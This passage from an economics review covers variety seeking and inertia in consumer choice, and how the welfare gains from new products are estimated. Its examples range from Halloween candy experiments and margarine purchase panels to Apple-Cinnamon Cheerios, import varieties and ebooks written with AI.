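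The houses were less than a minute apart, and the children did not eat the first bar before choosing the second, so neither satiation nor a change of mood explains the difference. Hedging doesn't explain it either, because a child with one of each bar can decide later which to eat, however many houses the bars came from. The experimenters also put out large piles of both bars so that children would not take one of each just to leave enough for others.

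Read and Loewenstein conclude that people who make several choices together follow a simple rule of spreading them out, and that people who make one choice take what they like best. The children's choices fit the first claim well. The second is less certain, because about half the children would also have ended up with one of each if they had all tossed a coin at each house. Many of the children may have had no strong favourite, so they would have lost nothing by taking one of each. The experiment was also small, and the researchers assigned children mostly by the direction they were walking.

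Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* that when people spread their choices evenly, what they choose depends on how the options are grouped. Suppose a menu lists apples, pears and chocolate. Someone who spreads her choices evenly over the items takes chocolate a third of the time. If the menu has one heading for fruit and another for chocolate, and she spreads her choices evenly over the headings, she takes chocolate half the time. Fox and colleagues found that grouping mattered in this way when people divided money among beneficiaries and when they chose what to consume, both from a menu and over future periods. This is the behavioural version of the problem with lists in the CES function, except that here the chooser makes the mistake.

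### Error, hedge or a preference about the set

Calling the extra variety a bias assumes that what people want on the day is what they really want. Read and Loewenstein's best evidence for this assumption comes from asking students who had chosen snacks in advance whether they would now prefer a different one. Of the 84 students with complete answers, 37 wanted at least one change, and 31 of those wanted less variety. Across all 84, the average number of different snacks fell from 2.09 to 1.8. But the other 47 were content with their original choices, and the revised average was still higher than the 1.61 for students who chose week by week.

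Someone could also value a varied set as a whole. Keinan and Kivetz (2010) propose that people collect new experiences to build an "experiential CV". A woman who wants to have tried every restaurant in town may not enjoy tonight's restaurant as much as her favourite, and asking her at the table which one she would rather be in would not capture the value she places on trying them all. The memory results in the song experiments allow for the same possibility. If she cares about the set, choosing everything together is the better method because it lets her see the whole set.

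This defence is not very convincing for snacks. The students who saw their earlier choices each week could have built a varied set, but half of them ate the same snack every time. The children could see the first bar in their bucket when they reached the second house. A preference for a varied set should not disappear when someone makes the same choices a minute apart.

A preference that does disappear could in theory cost a person money. Read and Loewenstein imagine a woman who has an orange and a candy bar. She prefers oranges to candy bars, but when she thinks about the pair, she likes one of each best. A trader persuades her to think about the candy bar alone, and she pays a little to exchange it for an orange. He then persuades her to think about the two oranges as a pair, and she pays again to get the candy bar back. Real people remember the first exchange and would probably refuse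 the second, but the example shows that no single ranking of the pairs describes what she wants.

Planners may also be following a rule that works well elsewhere. At home, most people can eat their yoghurts in any order, so buying several flavours is often a good hedge. Simonson and Winer (1992) found that larger yoghurt purchases include flavours the buyer does not usually choose. A student who shops this way every week might carry the habit into a classroom experiment where each snack is assigned to a set date, and there it would be a mistake. Researchers could test this by letting people swap snacks freely on the day and seeing whether they still want the mixture they chose.

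People may apply the same rule when they choose for others. Read and Loewenstein describe a party at which the host had bought several brands of good beer. The guests quickly finished her own favourite and left large quantities of the others. Read and Loewenstein think she should have bought only that brand. One party is weak evidence, and a mixture would have been better for guests with different favourites. The host could have found out whether their favourites differed by asking each guest what they wanted to drink.

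## Purchase records: variety seeking, inertia and differences between households

Household panels record what families buy over months or years. Researchers don't control these purchases as they would in an experiment, so it is hard to tell whether one purchase affected the next.

### Why repeat purchases are hard to interpret

Suppose a town has two brands of coffee, A and B. Half of the households buy A 80 percent of the time, the other half buy B 80 percent of the time, and no purchase depends on the one before. Each household then buys the same brand twice in a row with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so a researcher who pools all the households finds that 68 percent of purchases repeat the last one. This looks like inertia because each brand has half of the market, and she might therefore expect only 50 percent to be repeats.

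Differences in taste can also hide variety seeking. Suppose households that prefer A buy it again only 75 percent of the time after buying it, but always return to it after buying B. They buy A 80 percent of the time overall. If households that prefer B behave the same way towards B, 60 percent of all purchases repeat the last one. The pooled figure is above 50 percent even though every household is less likely to choose a brand it has just bought.

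Now suppose that all households have the same tastes, and each has a 68 percent chance of buying whichever brand it bought last. The repeat rate is again 68 percent. To distinguish these cases, a researcher can look at households that bought one of each brand and check whether the order affects what they buy next.

| Households | Repeat rate | Chance of A after buying A, then B | Chance of A after buying B, then A |
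|---|---|---|---|
| Different tastes, no effect of the last purchase | 68% | 50% | 50% |
| Same tastes, inertia | 68% | 32% | 68% |
| Different tastes, variety seeking | 60% | 62.5% | 37.5% |

In 1981 the economist James Heckman called persistence that comes from lasting differences between people "spurious state dependence." State dependence is true, or structural, when the past choice itself affects later choices.

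The order of purchases is evidence of inertia or variety seeking only if tastes stay fixed, because a household that prefers A one year and B the next will also tend to repeat its latest purchase. Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2024), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs*, prove that without further assumptions, choice records can never rule out that tastes explain everything. With two brands, the share of households that would repeat their last purchase, whichever brand it was, could be anywhere between zero and the repeat rate, which is 68 percent in the first row of the table. By the same reasoning, between 0 and 32 percent would switch, whichever brand they bought last. The ranges are so wide because the records show what a household did after buying A, but not what it would have done at that point if it had bought B instead.

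### Models of switching

In Givon's 1984 model, a household has a preference between the brands and a separate tendency to change. With two brands, let θ be the probability that it would choose A on preference alone, and v the probability that it switches just for the sake of switching. Then

chance of A after A = (1 − v) × θ, and chance of A after B = (1 − v) × θ + v.

In the coffee example, the variety-seeking households that prefer A have θ = 1 and v = 0.25. They like only A, but a quarter of the time they switch for variety. After they buy B, both their preference and their wish to switch lead them back to A. For inertial households, v is instead the probability of repeating the last brand regardless of preference.

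A single previous purchase may not be enough to predict the next one. Suppose a household buys A three times, then B three times, and so on. It repeats its last purchase two-thirds of the time, so a model based only on the last purchase would show inertia but not the switch after every third purchase. In 1986 Kahn, Kalwani and Morrison developed models in which the next choice can depend on the last two purchases. *Modeling Inertia and Variety Seeking Tendencies in Brand Choice Behavior* (Bawa, 1990) uses the number of consecutive purchases of the same brand, so a brand can become more attractive over the first few purchases and less attractive after that.

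Givon's model also treats every switch alike, although going from one cola to another is a smaller change than going from cola to lemonade. In *A Model of Stochastic Variety-Seeking* (Trivedi, Bass and Rao, 1994), the appeal of a brand depends on how its attributes compare with those of the brand last bought. The model also allows the strength of variety seeking to differ between people and from one purchase to the next. Its special cases include a household that ignores its last purchase and one that seeks only variety.

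These early models generally left out prices. If two brands go on sale alternately, a household that always buys the cheaper one will switch back and forth between them, and a model without prices will classify the household as variety seeking.

### A term for the last brand bought

The usual model today includes prices. On each shopping trip, the utility of brand j is

βⱼ − α·pⱼ + γ·(1 if j was the last brand bought, 0 otherwise) + a random term.

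Here βⱼ is how much the household likes the brand, pⱼ is its price and α measures how sensitive the household is to price. A positive γ means inertia, and a negative γ means variety seeking. Suppose a household chooses between two equally priced brands that it likes equally. If the random terms follow the distribution used in the logit model, it repeats its last purchase 73 percent of the time at γ = 1, 50 percent at γ = 0 and 27 percent at γ = −1. Dividing γ by α gives the monetary value of inertia.

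Researchers mostly rely on temporary discounts to separate γ from taste. Suppose a household usually buys A but switches to B because B is on sale. When prices return to normal, inertia makes the household more likely than usual to buy B again, and variety seeking makes it less likely.

Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2009), in *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia*, estimated such a model for 429 households that bought tub margarine and 355 that bought refrigerated orange juice between 1993 and 1995. Most earlier studies had assumed that households' tastes follow a bell curve. A bell curve fits badly if a brand has one group of devoted buyers and another that sees nothing special in it, and the estimate of γ may then reflect the devoted buyers' repeat purchases. Dubé and colleagues combined five bell curves to allow for separate groups, and found two such groups for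 Shedd's margarine. Even so, the model fitted the purchases much better with γ than without it. Using ten curves did not improve the fit.

They then tested several other explanations for the inertia:

- **Leftover differences in taste.** They shuffled the order of each household's trips and fitted the model again. If γ had only been capturing stable tastes, it would have improved the fit as much as before. After shuffling, it added almost nothing.
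- **Tastes that drift.** A household may prefer one brand for a few months for reasons the model leaves out. In that case, a purchase caused by a discount should not lead to repeat purchases. But inertia was about as strong after a discounted purchase as after any other, though slightly weaker for margarine.
- **The effort of searching.** Shoppers may repeat a purchase because they don't want to examine the shelf. A display that draws attention to a rival should then weaken inertia. Displays for orange juice increased sales but left inertia almost unchanged.
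- **Learning.** Households may stay with a brand because they know less about the others. Inertia should then fade as they gain experience with a brand, but it did not.

The last test provides little evidence about learning in general, because most of these households had probably known the brands for years. Dubé and colleagues also compared shoppers over 35 with younger ones, but for orange juice the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large difference in either direction.

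For the median household, inertia was worth 28 percent of the price of margarine and 21 percent of the price of orange juice. For a quarter of households, it was worth at least 75 percent of the price of margarine.

### Records that start in the middle

Most panels begin after a household has been shopping for years, so the researcher does not know what it bought just before the first recorded purchase. *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* (Simonov, Dubé and colleagues, 2019) shows that two common ways of handling this missing information cause large errors in opposite directions.

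One approach is to assume that the household had no previous brand when the records began. The model then attributes the first recorded purchase entirely to taste and underestimates inertia. The other approach is to use the first recorded purchase as the previous brand but treat it as random. If a family has always preferred A and keeps buying it, the model then attributes some of the later purchases to the first one rather than to taste, and so overestimates inertia.

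The table compares average estimates of γ under these assumptions with corrected estimates. The simulation used 2,000 artificial households, each making 30 shopping trips.

| Data | Start with no last brand | Treat the first brand as chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with a true average of 1 | 0.76 | 3.04 | 1.07 |
| Margarine, 1993–95 | 0.67 | 3.10 | 1.14 |
| Margarine, 2006–11 | 0.65 | 2.64 | 1.03 |

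Simonov and colleagues estimate the bias at a factor of up to 2 to 2.5, and in these two margarine panels it ranges from about 1.6 to 2.7. The errors are large because many households rarely switch. In the simulation, 45 percent of households never changed brand over the 30 trips, so their records provided little evidence to distinguish inertia from taste.

The correction estimates how often, in the long run, a household with given tastes and inertia would have each brand as its last purchase, and uses these frequencies as the probabilities for its starting brand. This assumes that buying patterns have stabilized, which is reasonable for margarine but would not be for a new product. Dubé and colleagues had studied the same 1993–95 margarine purchases but started each household with no last brand. The corrected estimate of inertia is about 70 percent higher than theirs.

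These errors are much smaller when people seek variety. In a simulation with a true average γ of −1 and at least five purchases per household, the two shortcuts produced estimates of −0.82 and −0.92. Variety seekers switch often, so their records contain more information about how the last purchase affects them and depend less on their starting brand. If most margarine buyers strongly sought variety, mistakes about the starting brand would probably not have made them look inertial.

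### Hurricanes and bottled water

Discounts are an imperfect natural experiment because a brand that is on sale this week may also have new advertising or a better place on the shelf, and these may still be there next week. A household that buys the brand again may be responding to the advertising or shelf position rather than to its last purchase.

Levine and Seiler (2022), in *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*, used hurricanes to study brand choice. Before a storm, people rush to buy bottled water, and shops seem to run out of some brands. They had no direct records of empty shelves, but across 14 hurricanes between 2006 and 2017, spending on water rose sharply just before the storm. The share of purchased brands that were new to the household then rose from about 20 percent to about 30 percent for two weeks.

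They compared each household's first purchase after the storm with its last one before it, skipping what it bought during the storm. If tastes are fixed and the last purchase has no effect, the chance that two purchases by the same household match doesn't depend on how many others come between them. With different tastes and no inertia, as in the coffee example, the matching rate is 68 percent whether the purchases are consecutive or have one in between. With inertia and identical tastes, the rate falls from 68 to 56 percent when one purchase comes in between. It should fall further if that purchase is often a brand the household wouldn't otherwise have chosen, bought because the shop had run out. With the variety-seeking households, the rate would rise from 60 to 70 percent in ordinary times.

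| 1,430 households | Share of brands that match |
|---|---|
| Last purchase before the storm, compared with the one before it | 66.1% |
| First purchase during the storm, compared with the last one before it | 60.0% |
| First purchase after the storm, compared with the last one before it | 68.2% |

Households returned to their old brands at once, so Levine and Seiler found no evidence of inertia. The rise from 66.1 to 68.2 percent is consistent with mild variety seeking, but it could easily be due to chance. When they fitted the usual model to purchases of bottled water, they estimated about as much inertia as Simonov and colleagues had found for margarine. The model predicted a lasting effect from the storms that was far outside the range their estimates allowed.

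This is good evidence that the usual model can indicate inertia even when a forced switch has no lasting effect. It is less clear that the same is true of other products, because people may care little about which water they drink and may form no attachment to a brand they bought only because it was the last one left. Levine and Seiler checked whether unusual storm purchases explained the result, and found no significant effect among households that bought large quantities, those that bought smaller quantities, or those that bought popular brands.

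Kong and colleagues made fewer assumptions than the usual model and estimated a range. They assumed, among other things, that past prices affect today's choice only through the last purchase. Across eight kinds of product, including coffee, yoghurt and deodorant, they estimated that inertia accounted for between 10.8 and 72.2 percent of choices. They got similar results when they used past in-store displays instead of past prices. However, both versions are open to the objection about discounts, since an advertising campaign or a better shelf position may outlast a discount or a display.

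### The same shop or a different one

*The Impact of Switching Stores on State Dependence in Brand Choice* (Thomadsen, 2012, preliminary draft) reports that shoppers are more likely to buy the same brand as last time if they return to the same shop. If people gain utility from staying with a brand, the shop should not matter. Across 18 kinds of supermarket product, shoppers repeated their last brand on 42.5 percent of occasions when they returned to the same shop and 34.0 percent when they went to a different one. Part of the gap arises because the second shop may not sell the brand. But in a model that accounts for availability and price, the median shopper's extra inertia in the same shop was worth 33 cents, or 12 percent of the average price.

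When people went back to a shop after buying elsewhere, their last purchase in that shop influenced them more than their most recent purchase. Satiation or a changed taste would depend on what they had recently eaten or drunk, wherever they bought it. Thomadsen suggests that people may search more in an unfamiliar shop, or that familiar surroundings may trigger a habit. In either case, γ partly measures how people get round a shop quickly, which has little to do with how much they enjoy having the same thing again.

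### Brands and flavours

These studies of inertia all concern averages, so some households may still seek variety. In the corrected estimates for margarine in 1993–95, γ has a mean of 1.14 and a standard deviation of 1.32 across households. If γ is normally distributed, as Simonov and colleagues assumed, about 19 percent of households have a negative γ, which indicates variety seeking. Their two uncorrected methods give 25 and 13 percent. These percentages depend on the assumed shape of the distribution's lower tail, so they are weak evidence that variety-seeking households exist.

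Kong and colleagues found another hint that some households seek variety. They considered adding the assumption that none do, but dropped it because, once they accounted for prices, it usually left no pattern of behaviour that matched the purchase records exactly. However, sampling error could explain the mismatch, and their statistical tests mostly did not reject the assumption.

A larger reason for the lack of variety seeking in these studies may be that they looked at brands. Suppose a woman buys the same brand of yoghurt every week but alternates between strawberry and peach. Her repeat rate is 100 percent for brands and zero for flavours. A researcher who studied only brands might call her inertial, while one who studied flavours would call her variety seeking.

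Levine and Seiler's figures for households in areas later affected by hurricanes show how much the description of purchases matters. They count each barcode as a separate product, so a different size or pack is also a different product.

| | Same brand as last time | Same product as last time |
|---|---|---|
| Bottled water | 66% | 44% |
| Margarine | 69% | 55% |
| Orange juice | 66% | 46% |

Of the orange juice purchases that stayed with the same brand, about three in ten were of a different product.

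In a 2001 article, J. Jeffrey Inman reported that people switch between flavours more than between brands. He attributed this to sensory-specific satiety, the effect seen in the eating experiments. Most of the inertia studies could not have detected switching between flavours. Simonov and colleagues combined 31 margarine products in the 2006–11 panel into four brands. Kong and colleagues combined versions of a brand when their prices moved closely together, as the prices of different flavours often do.

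The choice of products matters too, since most people don't buy margarine, mayonnaise, deodorant or toothbrushes for excitement. In van Trijp's panel, which he also analysed with Wayne Hoyer and Inman in a 1996 article, people switched for variety's sake more often when they bought a product largely for pleasure. They may have been wrong about why they switched, but their stated reasons can at least separate switches made for variety from those caused by a discount or an empty shelf.

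### Cupboards and families

The same eating habits can look like variety seeking or inertia in a purchase record, because the record shows when a household buys food rather than when anyone eats it. Suppose a man eats the same mixture of strawberry and peach yoghurt every week, and a box of each flavour lasts him two weeks. If the boxes run out in alternate weeks, he buys strawberry one week and peach the next. His repeat rate is zero, so he looks like a strong variety seeker. If both boxes run out together, he buys one of each every fortnight. Every basket then contains the same flavours, so he looks completely inertial.

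Storing food at home can therefore change the sign of the estimated effect. Dubé and colleagues thought stockpiling mattered little in their data because more than 80 percent of purchases were for a single unit. That makes bulk buying during sales an unlikely explanation for their results, but it doesn't rule out an effect from storing food at home, since someone who replaces whichever box has run out also buys one unit at a time.

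The same records could come from a couple who never vary what they eat. If he eats only strawberry and she eats only peach, their household will seem to seek variety when their boxes run out in alternate weeks and to be inertial when they run out together. Allowing for differences between households does not solve this problem, because the difference is within the household.

The time between purchases offers a partial test. If people switch because they are tired of a flavour, they should switch more after a short gap than after a long one. But the gaps in these panels are often too long for this test. In the records that Kong and colleagues used, the average household bought one of the selected yoghurts only about 13 times in four years, or once every 16 weeks. People could tire of a flavour within days and recover long before their next recorded purchase. McAlister's soft-drink study avoided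 these problems because she asked individual students what they had drunk.

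## Price and trade data: measuring the value of added products

Purchase records show how people choose among the products on sale, but reveal much less about what they gained when a product arrived or would lose if it disappeared. Economists usually estimate these gains and losses from prices and total sales.

### A new product as a price cut

The basic idea comes from a 1940 paper by the economist John Hicks on comparing national income between years when some goods were rationed or did not yet exist. Hicks treated a good that had not been invented like a good with a ration of zero. He then treated its arrival as a fall in price from its reservation price, at which nobody would buy it, to its actual price.

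Suppose a baker introduces a rye loaf at £3 and sells 100 a week. At £5 she would sell none, and each 2p off that price brings one more sale. The keenest buyer gains almost £2, the least keen gains almost nothing, and the average gain is £1. The loaf is therefore worth £100 a week to her customers beyond what they pay for it. If a similar loaf were already on sale, she might sell none at £3.20, and the gain would be only £10. An ordinary price index leaves out the gain in both cases because it includes the loaf only once it is on sale at £3.

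### Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios

Hausman (1996), in *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, applied this method to Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, which General Mills launched in 1989. The cereal might seem to add little, since shoppers could already buy ordinary Cheerios and Honey-Nut Cheerios.

Hausman used 137 weeks of supermarket sales from seven American metropolitan areas. He assumed that people decide how much to spend on cereal, divide that amount among adult, children's and family cereals, and then choose brands within each group. For the family group, which included all three kinds of Cheerios, he estimated from the data how closely any two brands substituted for each other.

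He estimated a reservation price of $7.14 a pound, about twice the average price of $3.48. The gain to American shoppers came to $78.1 million a year, or 31 cents a person. His sales figures imply that this was about 45 cents for every dollar they spent on the cereal. (A CES function fitted to the same sales gave a gain about three times as large.)

No shop in the data charged as much as $7.14, so Hausman had to extend the demand curve beyond the prices he observed. As a check, he also extended it in a straight line from the actual price. If sales fall more and more slowly as the price rises, the straight line reaches zero sales at too low a price and so gives a minimum for the reservation price. That minimum was still about 65 percent above the actual price.

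Timothy Bresnahan, who commented on the paper in the same volume, doubted Hausman's estimate of the demand curve's slope. To measure how shoppers respond to prices, Hausman needed price changes unrelated to changes in demand, so he looked at prices in other cities. If a cereal became more expensive in Boston and Chicago together, he attributed the rise to production costs. But a national advertising campaign could also raise the price in both cities. Suppose a 10 percent price rise would by itself cut sales by 30 percent, but the campaign behind it limits the fall to 20 percent. Hausman's method would then understate shoppers' sensitivity to price and overstate the reservation price. The straight-line check would not reveal the error because it uses the same slope.

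Hausman had suggested that supermarkets may not adjust their prices to demand from week to week. Bresnahan thought it unwise to assume that retailers hear nothing about advertising campaigns in advance. His objection is a good reason to think the estimate is too high, but it doesn't show by how much.

Hausman and Bresnahan also disagreed about the prices of other cereals. Hausman calculated that General Mills could now charge more for its existing Cheerios, since some of the customers it drove away would buy the new flavour instead. These higher prices reduced his estimate of the gain from the new flavour to $66.8 million. Bresnahan replied that Hausman had held rival firms' prices fixed, although a new competitor usually pushes them down.

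Hausman's broadest claim was that the official price index for cereal might be about 25 percent too high, because brands less than ten years old made up about a quarter of sales and their reservation prices might also be twice their actual prices. This calculation assumes that people would have bought just as much of the new brands at double the price, but a reservation price is by definition the price at which they would have bought none. If buyers gained 45 cents for each dollar they spent on new brands, the index would be about 11 percent too high. Even that figure extrapolates from an unusually successful cereal, since more than half of the roughly 190 brands that companies introduced between 1980 and 1992 had already disappeared.

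### Feenstra's correction

In 1994 Robert Feenstra published a method that does not require a separate demand curve for every new product. Its price is the assumption that people have CES preferences. The lowest cost of one unit of utility is then

e = (p₁^(1−σ) + … + pₙ^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ)).

Each good's share of spending is its own term, p^(1−σ), divided by the sum of all the terms. Let λ be the share of spending that goes to continuing goods, meaning those on sale in both of the years under comparison. Their terms add up to λ times the whole sum, so

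e = (the cost with continuing goods alone) × λ^(1/(σ−1)).

Dividing this year's cost by the earlier year's gives

change in the cost of living = change in the cost with continuing goods alone × (λ now / λ then)^(1/(σ−1)).

An ordinary price index approximates the first factor. The second factor corrects that index for goods that have entered or left the market. The goods can differ in quality, as long as each continuing good's quality stays the same over time.

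The table shows how much the cost of living falls when new goods make up 10 percent of spending and the prices of continuing goods do not change.

| σ | No goods vanish | Goods with 5 percent of earlier spending vanish |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| 6.5 | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 11 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Because the correction uses spending shares, new yoghurts that nobody buys have no effect on it. It can also handle changes in how goods are listed, provided the analyst classifies the goods correctly. Suppose yoghurt takes 20 percent of spending, and a shop begins to list strawberry and peach separately, at 10 percent each. An analyst who treats strawberry as the old product and peach as a new one will find a 5.1 percent fall in the cost of living at σ = 3, although only the listing has changed.

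He can avoid this by leaving yoghurt out of the continuing goods, which the formula allows. Then λ is 0.8 in both years and the correction disappears. If peach really were a new flavour that people valued, they would spend more on yoghurt overall, λ would fall below 0.8, and the formula would show the gain. Feenstra's method depends on whether people change what they buy, whereas a CES function applied to a list of activities counted swimming twice when the leisure centre split its listing.

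### Imports from more countries

Feenstra applied his method to eight goods. Broda and Weinstein (2004), in *Globalization and the Gains from Variety*, extended it to all American imports from 1972 to 2001, which required nearly 30,000 estimates of σ. They define a variety as one category of good from one country, such as French red wine. In 1972 the United States imported 7,731 goods from an average of 9.7 countries each, or 74,667 varieties. By 2001 it imported 16,390 goods from an average of 15.8 countries each, or 259,215 varieties, an increase they describe as almost fourfold. China went from supplying 510 kinds of goods to 10,199.

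Broda and Weinstein estimated that ignoring these changes overstated the rise in import prices by about 1.2 percentage points a year. Over the whole period, their corrected index fell by 28 percent relative to the ordinary one. The gain to the whole economy was much smaller, at 2.8 percent of GDP, because imports were a small share of GDP, growing from about 5 percent to more than 11 percent over roughly the same years. They revised the estimated gain to 2.6 percent in the version published in 2006.

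Counting varieties by country can overstate or understate the number of new products. If a company moves a toy factory from Japan to China, the same toy counts as a new variety, while a second French vineyard that starts exporting red wine adds nothing to the count. The estimates of σ partly correct the first error, since σ should be high, and the gain small, where a good is much the same wherever it comes from. They don't correct for American products that disappear because of imports. The model treats everything made at home as a single good, so 2.8 percent is the gain from new imports before subtracting any loss of domestic variety.

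In *Variety Growth and World Welfare*, Broda and Weinstein made a rougher calculation for the 20 largest importing countries. They had only 433 broad categories of goods, so they counted the countries that supplied each one and treated all suppliers as equally important. They used σ = 2 because it roughly reproduced their American result, and σ = 5 because it was closer to other researchers' estimates.

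| Importer | Suppliers per good, 1972 | Suppliers per good, 1997 | Gain in real income, σ = 2 | Gain in real income, σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31.4 | 42.7 | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| Germany | 29.1 | 38.2 | 8.9% | 2.3% |
| China | 4.9 | 20.7 | 26.9% | 7.5% |
| South Korea | 5.9 | 16.8 | 30.8% | 8.8% |

The United States gained the least of the 20 countries, partly because it already bought from many countries and imports were a small share of its economy. The ranking is more believable than the estimated percentage gains, which shrink by about 70 percent or more when σ rises from 2 to 5.

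### Books

In 2003 Erik Brynjolfsson, Yu Hu and Michael Smith estimated that readers gained between $731 million and $1.03 billion in 2000 from online shops selling obscure books that ordinary bookshops did not stock. This was several times what readers gained from lower prices online. The estimate assumes that demand for these books has a constant elasticity, between 1.56 and 1.79. The gain is then spending divided by one less than the elasticity, so each dollar spent on obscure books brought readers a further $1.27 to $1.79 of value. That is about three or four times Hausman's figure for the cereal. Part of the difference comes from the assumed demand curve, which has no reservation price, though people may well also care more about finding a particular book than a particular cereal.

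Authors have since begun to release books much faster. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, studied the roughly ten million ebooks released on Amazon between 2020 and 2025. Monthly releases tripled, from about 100,000 in 2022 to over 300,000 in late 2025, as authors began to use large language models, AI systems that generate text. Reimers and Waldfogel ran passages from about 48,000 of the books through detection software, which found AI-written text in more than half of those released in 2025.

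They used the number of reader ratings as a proxy for sales, after checking that the two were closely related. They then used a logit model to compare the value to readers of each year's new books with the value of only those with no detected AI text. Books with detected AI text raised the total by 0.44 percent in 2023, 3.26 percent in 2024 and 7.23 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure ranges from 3.2 to 9.8 percent, depending on how readily readers are assumed to substitute one book for another.

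As in Feenstra's formula, the gain depends on how much people use the new products. All three figures for 2025 imply that AI books accounted for about 12 percent of readers' use of that year's new books, though they made up more than half of the titles. The comparison leaves out books from earlier years, so the gain relative to all the books a reader could choose from is smaller. The model also doesn't include the time readers spend sorting through three times as many new titles.

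The calculation assumes that the books without AI text would have been the same if AI had not been available. The evidence for this is fairly good, because the number of these books and readers' use of them stayed about the same. The assumption would be poor in some other markets. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) found that AI images in an online marketplace crowded out images made without AI, although variety and quality rose overall. A fair estimate for that marketplace would have to subtract the value of the lost images.

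The estimates for books are also still changing. In January 2026 Reimers and Waldfogel suggested that AI could eventually raise the value readers get from the book market by a quarter to a half. This was a long-run projection, so it is not directly comparable with the figures for single years. In a later revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, they describe the gain as modest.

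### Asking people what they would accept

Many new products are free, so there are no price changes from which to estimate a demand curve. Researchers can instead ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up a product. *What is Generative AI Worth?* reports two such surveys of American adults about generative AI. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the average answer rose from $98 to $124.50 a month, and the number of adult users grew from 98 million to 115 million. Together, these increases raised the estimated total gain from $116 billion to $172 billion a year. The median answer in the second survey was only $11.40, so a minority of people who gave very high answers accounted for most of the total. Both surveys measure the value of having generative AI at all. To measure the value of variety, researchers would have to ask how much people would accept to give up one AI tool while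 keeping the rest.

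## How far the measured gains depend on the assumed function

The gain from a new product depends on its demand curve all the way up to the reservation price. Economists usually have few or no sales figures for the upper part of the curve, as in Hausman's cereal study, so they have to assume its shape.

### Three curves through the same point

Suppose a household spends 10 percent of its grocery budget on a new cereal, and a one percent rise in the cereal's price would cut its purchases by 6.5 percent. Three common demand curves can match both figures, and they predict nearly the same purchases after a small price change.

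| Demand curve | Price at which purchases stop | Gain per dollar spent on the cereal | Gain as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 15% above today's | 8 cents | 0.8% |
| Translog | 20% above today's | 9 cents | 0.9% |
| Constant elasticity (CES) | none | 18 cents | 1.8% |

The straight line reaches zero after a price rise of 1/6.5, or 15 percent. The household would pay up to 15 percent extra for the first box and nothing extra for the last, so its average gain is half of 15 percent. In general, for a good with budget share s and elasticity σ, Diewert and Feenstra (2019), in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, calculate a gain of s/(2σ) for the straight line and s/(σ−1) for constant elasticity. The first is always less than half of the second. Under the translog function, the good's share of spending falls in a straight line as the logarithm of its price rises.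 This gives s/(2(σ−1)), which is exactly half the constant-elasticity figure. (Feenstra's CES formula gives 1.9 percent instead of 1.8, because it allows for the cereal taking up a noticeable part of the budget.)

At an elasticity of 6.5, most of the gap between the CES and straight-line gains comes from purchases at prices 15 to 100 percent above today's, where straight-line demand is zero. The infinite reservation price under CES contributes little to the gap, because only 2 percent of the CES gain comes from prices above twice today's.

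At lower elasticities, much more of the gain comes from very high prices. At the elasticities in the 2003 study of obscure books, 58 to 68 percent of it comes from prices above twice the actual price, so the estimate depends mainly on how many books readers would still buy if the price more than doubled.

### Frozen juice

Diewert and Feenstra compared functions using sales of 19 frozen juices in one Chicago supermarket over 39 four-week periods between 1989 and 1994. Two of the juices first went on sale in the ninth period. The estimated gain to shoppers from their arrival was 0.73 percent of spending on frozen juice with a CES function, but only 0.13 percent with a quadratic function.

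The quadratic function allows every pair of juices to interact differently. It gave reservation prices ranging from about $1.40 to $2.30 for the two missing juices, which cost $1.99 and $1.91 when they arrived.

Diewert and Feenstra attribute roughly half of the gap to the shape of the curves, as in the cereal example. The rest arises because estimated demand for the new juices is at least twice as elastic with the quadratic function as with CES. CES has a single σ for all 19 juices, so the new ones can't be closer substitutes than the others. Each of the two differences is a little more than a factor of two, and multiplied together they give a gap of more than a factor of five.

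The evidence for the difference in elasticity is fairly weak. A full quadratic function for 19 juices has 190 parameters. Diewert and Feenstra simplified it to 111 parameters and estimated them from 680 observations. For two of the juices, the fitted function explained about 5 percent or less of the variation in price. Their first two methods of calculating the gains implied that shoppers had lost 0.17 and 0.09 percent from having more juices to choose from. They traced this result to a price comparison that is valid for CES but not for the quadratic function, and then compared utilities directly. The fivefold gap also comes from just two new products in one shop.

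When sales don't fit a CES function, an economist can also attribute the mismatch to a change in tastes. Suppose σ is 5, the price of one juice falls by 10 percent relative to the others, and its relative unit sales double. CES predicts a rise of only 69 percent. Stephen Redding and David Weinstein, whose work Diewert and Feenstra discuss, would infer that people now like the juice more, and would add a further gain to the one from the lower price. Diewert and Feenstra instead question the CES function. If tastes have not changed, the doubling implies an elasticity of about 6.6, which lowers the CES gain from each dollar spent on a new juice from 25 cents to 18.

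### Ten kinds of groceries

Melser (2025), in the conference presentation *Reassessing the Welfare Gains from Changes in Product Variety*, compared several functions on a much larger set of records, covering ten product groups, including beer, cereal and toilet paper, in New York supermarkets from 2006 to 2020. The number of kinds in each group ranged from about 600 for peanut butter to about 3,000 for cereal. He found that translog functions gave gains broadly similar to those from CES.

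He also found that CES gains were generally smaller when he estimated a weight for every product instead of using Feenstra's formula. The formula relies on the spending shares of arriving and departing goods, and products often have unusual shares in their first and last months. For example, a shop might keep replacing one cereal with another that is equally good. Each cereal takes 4 percent of spending in its first month and 1 percent in its last, while the shop runs down its stock. At σ = 6.5, the formula gives a 0.6 percent fall in the cost of living with every replacement, although the range never improves. If each cereal has a fixed weight instead, the effects of the arrival and the departure cancel out.

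Fixed weights treat real changes in taste over 15 years as errors, so Melser also estimated separate weights for each pair of periods he compared.

Translog's limited flexibility might partly explain why his results differ from those of the frozen juice study. The simplest translog function has only as many parameters as CES, and the more general one he used has about twice as many. Neither allows a separate interaction for each pair of products, so both may miss the differences in elasticity that accounted for half of the gap in the juice study.

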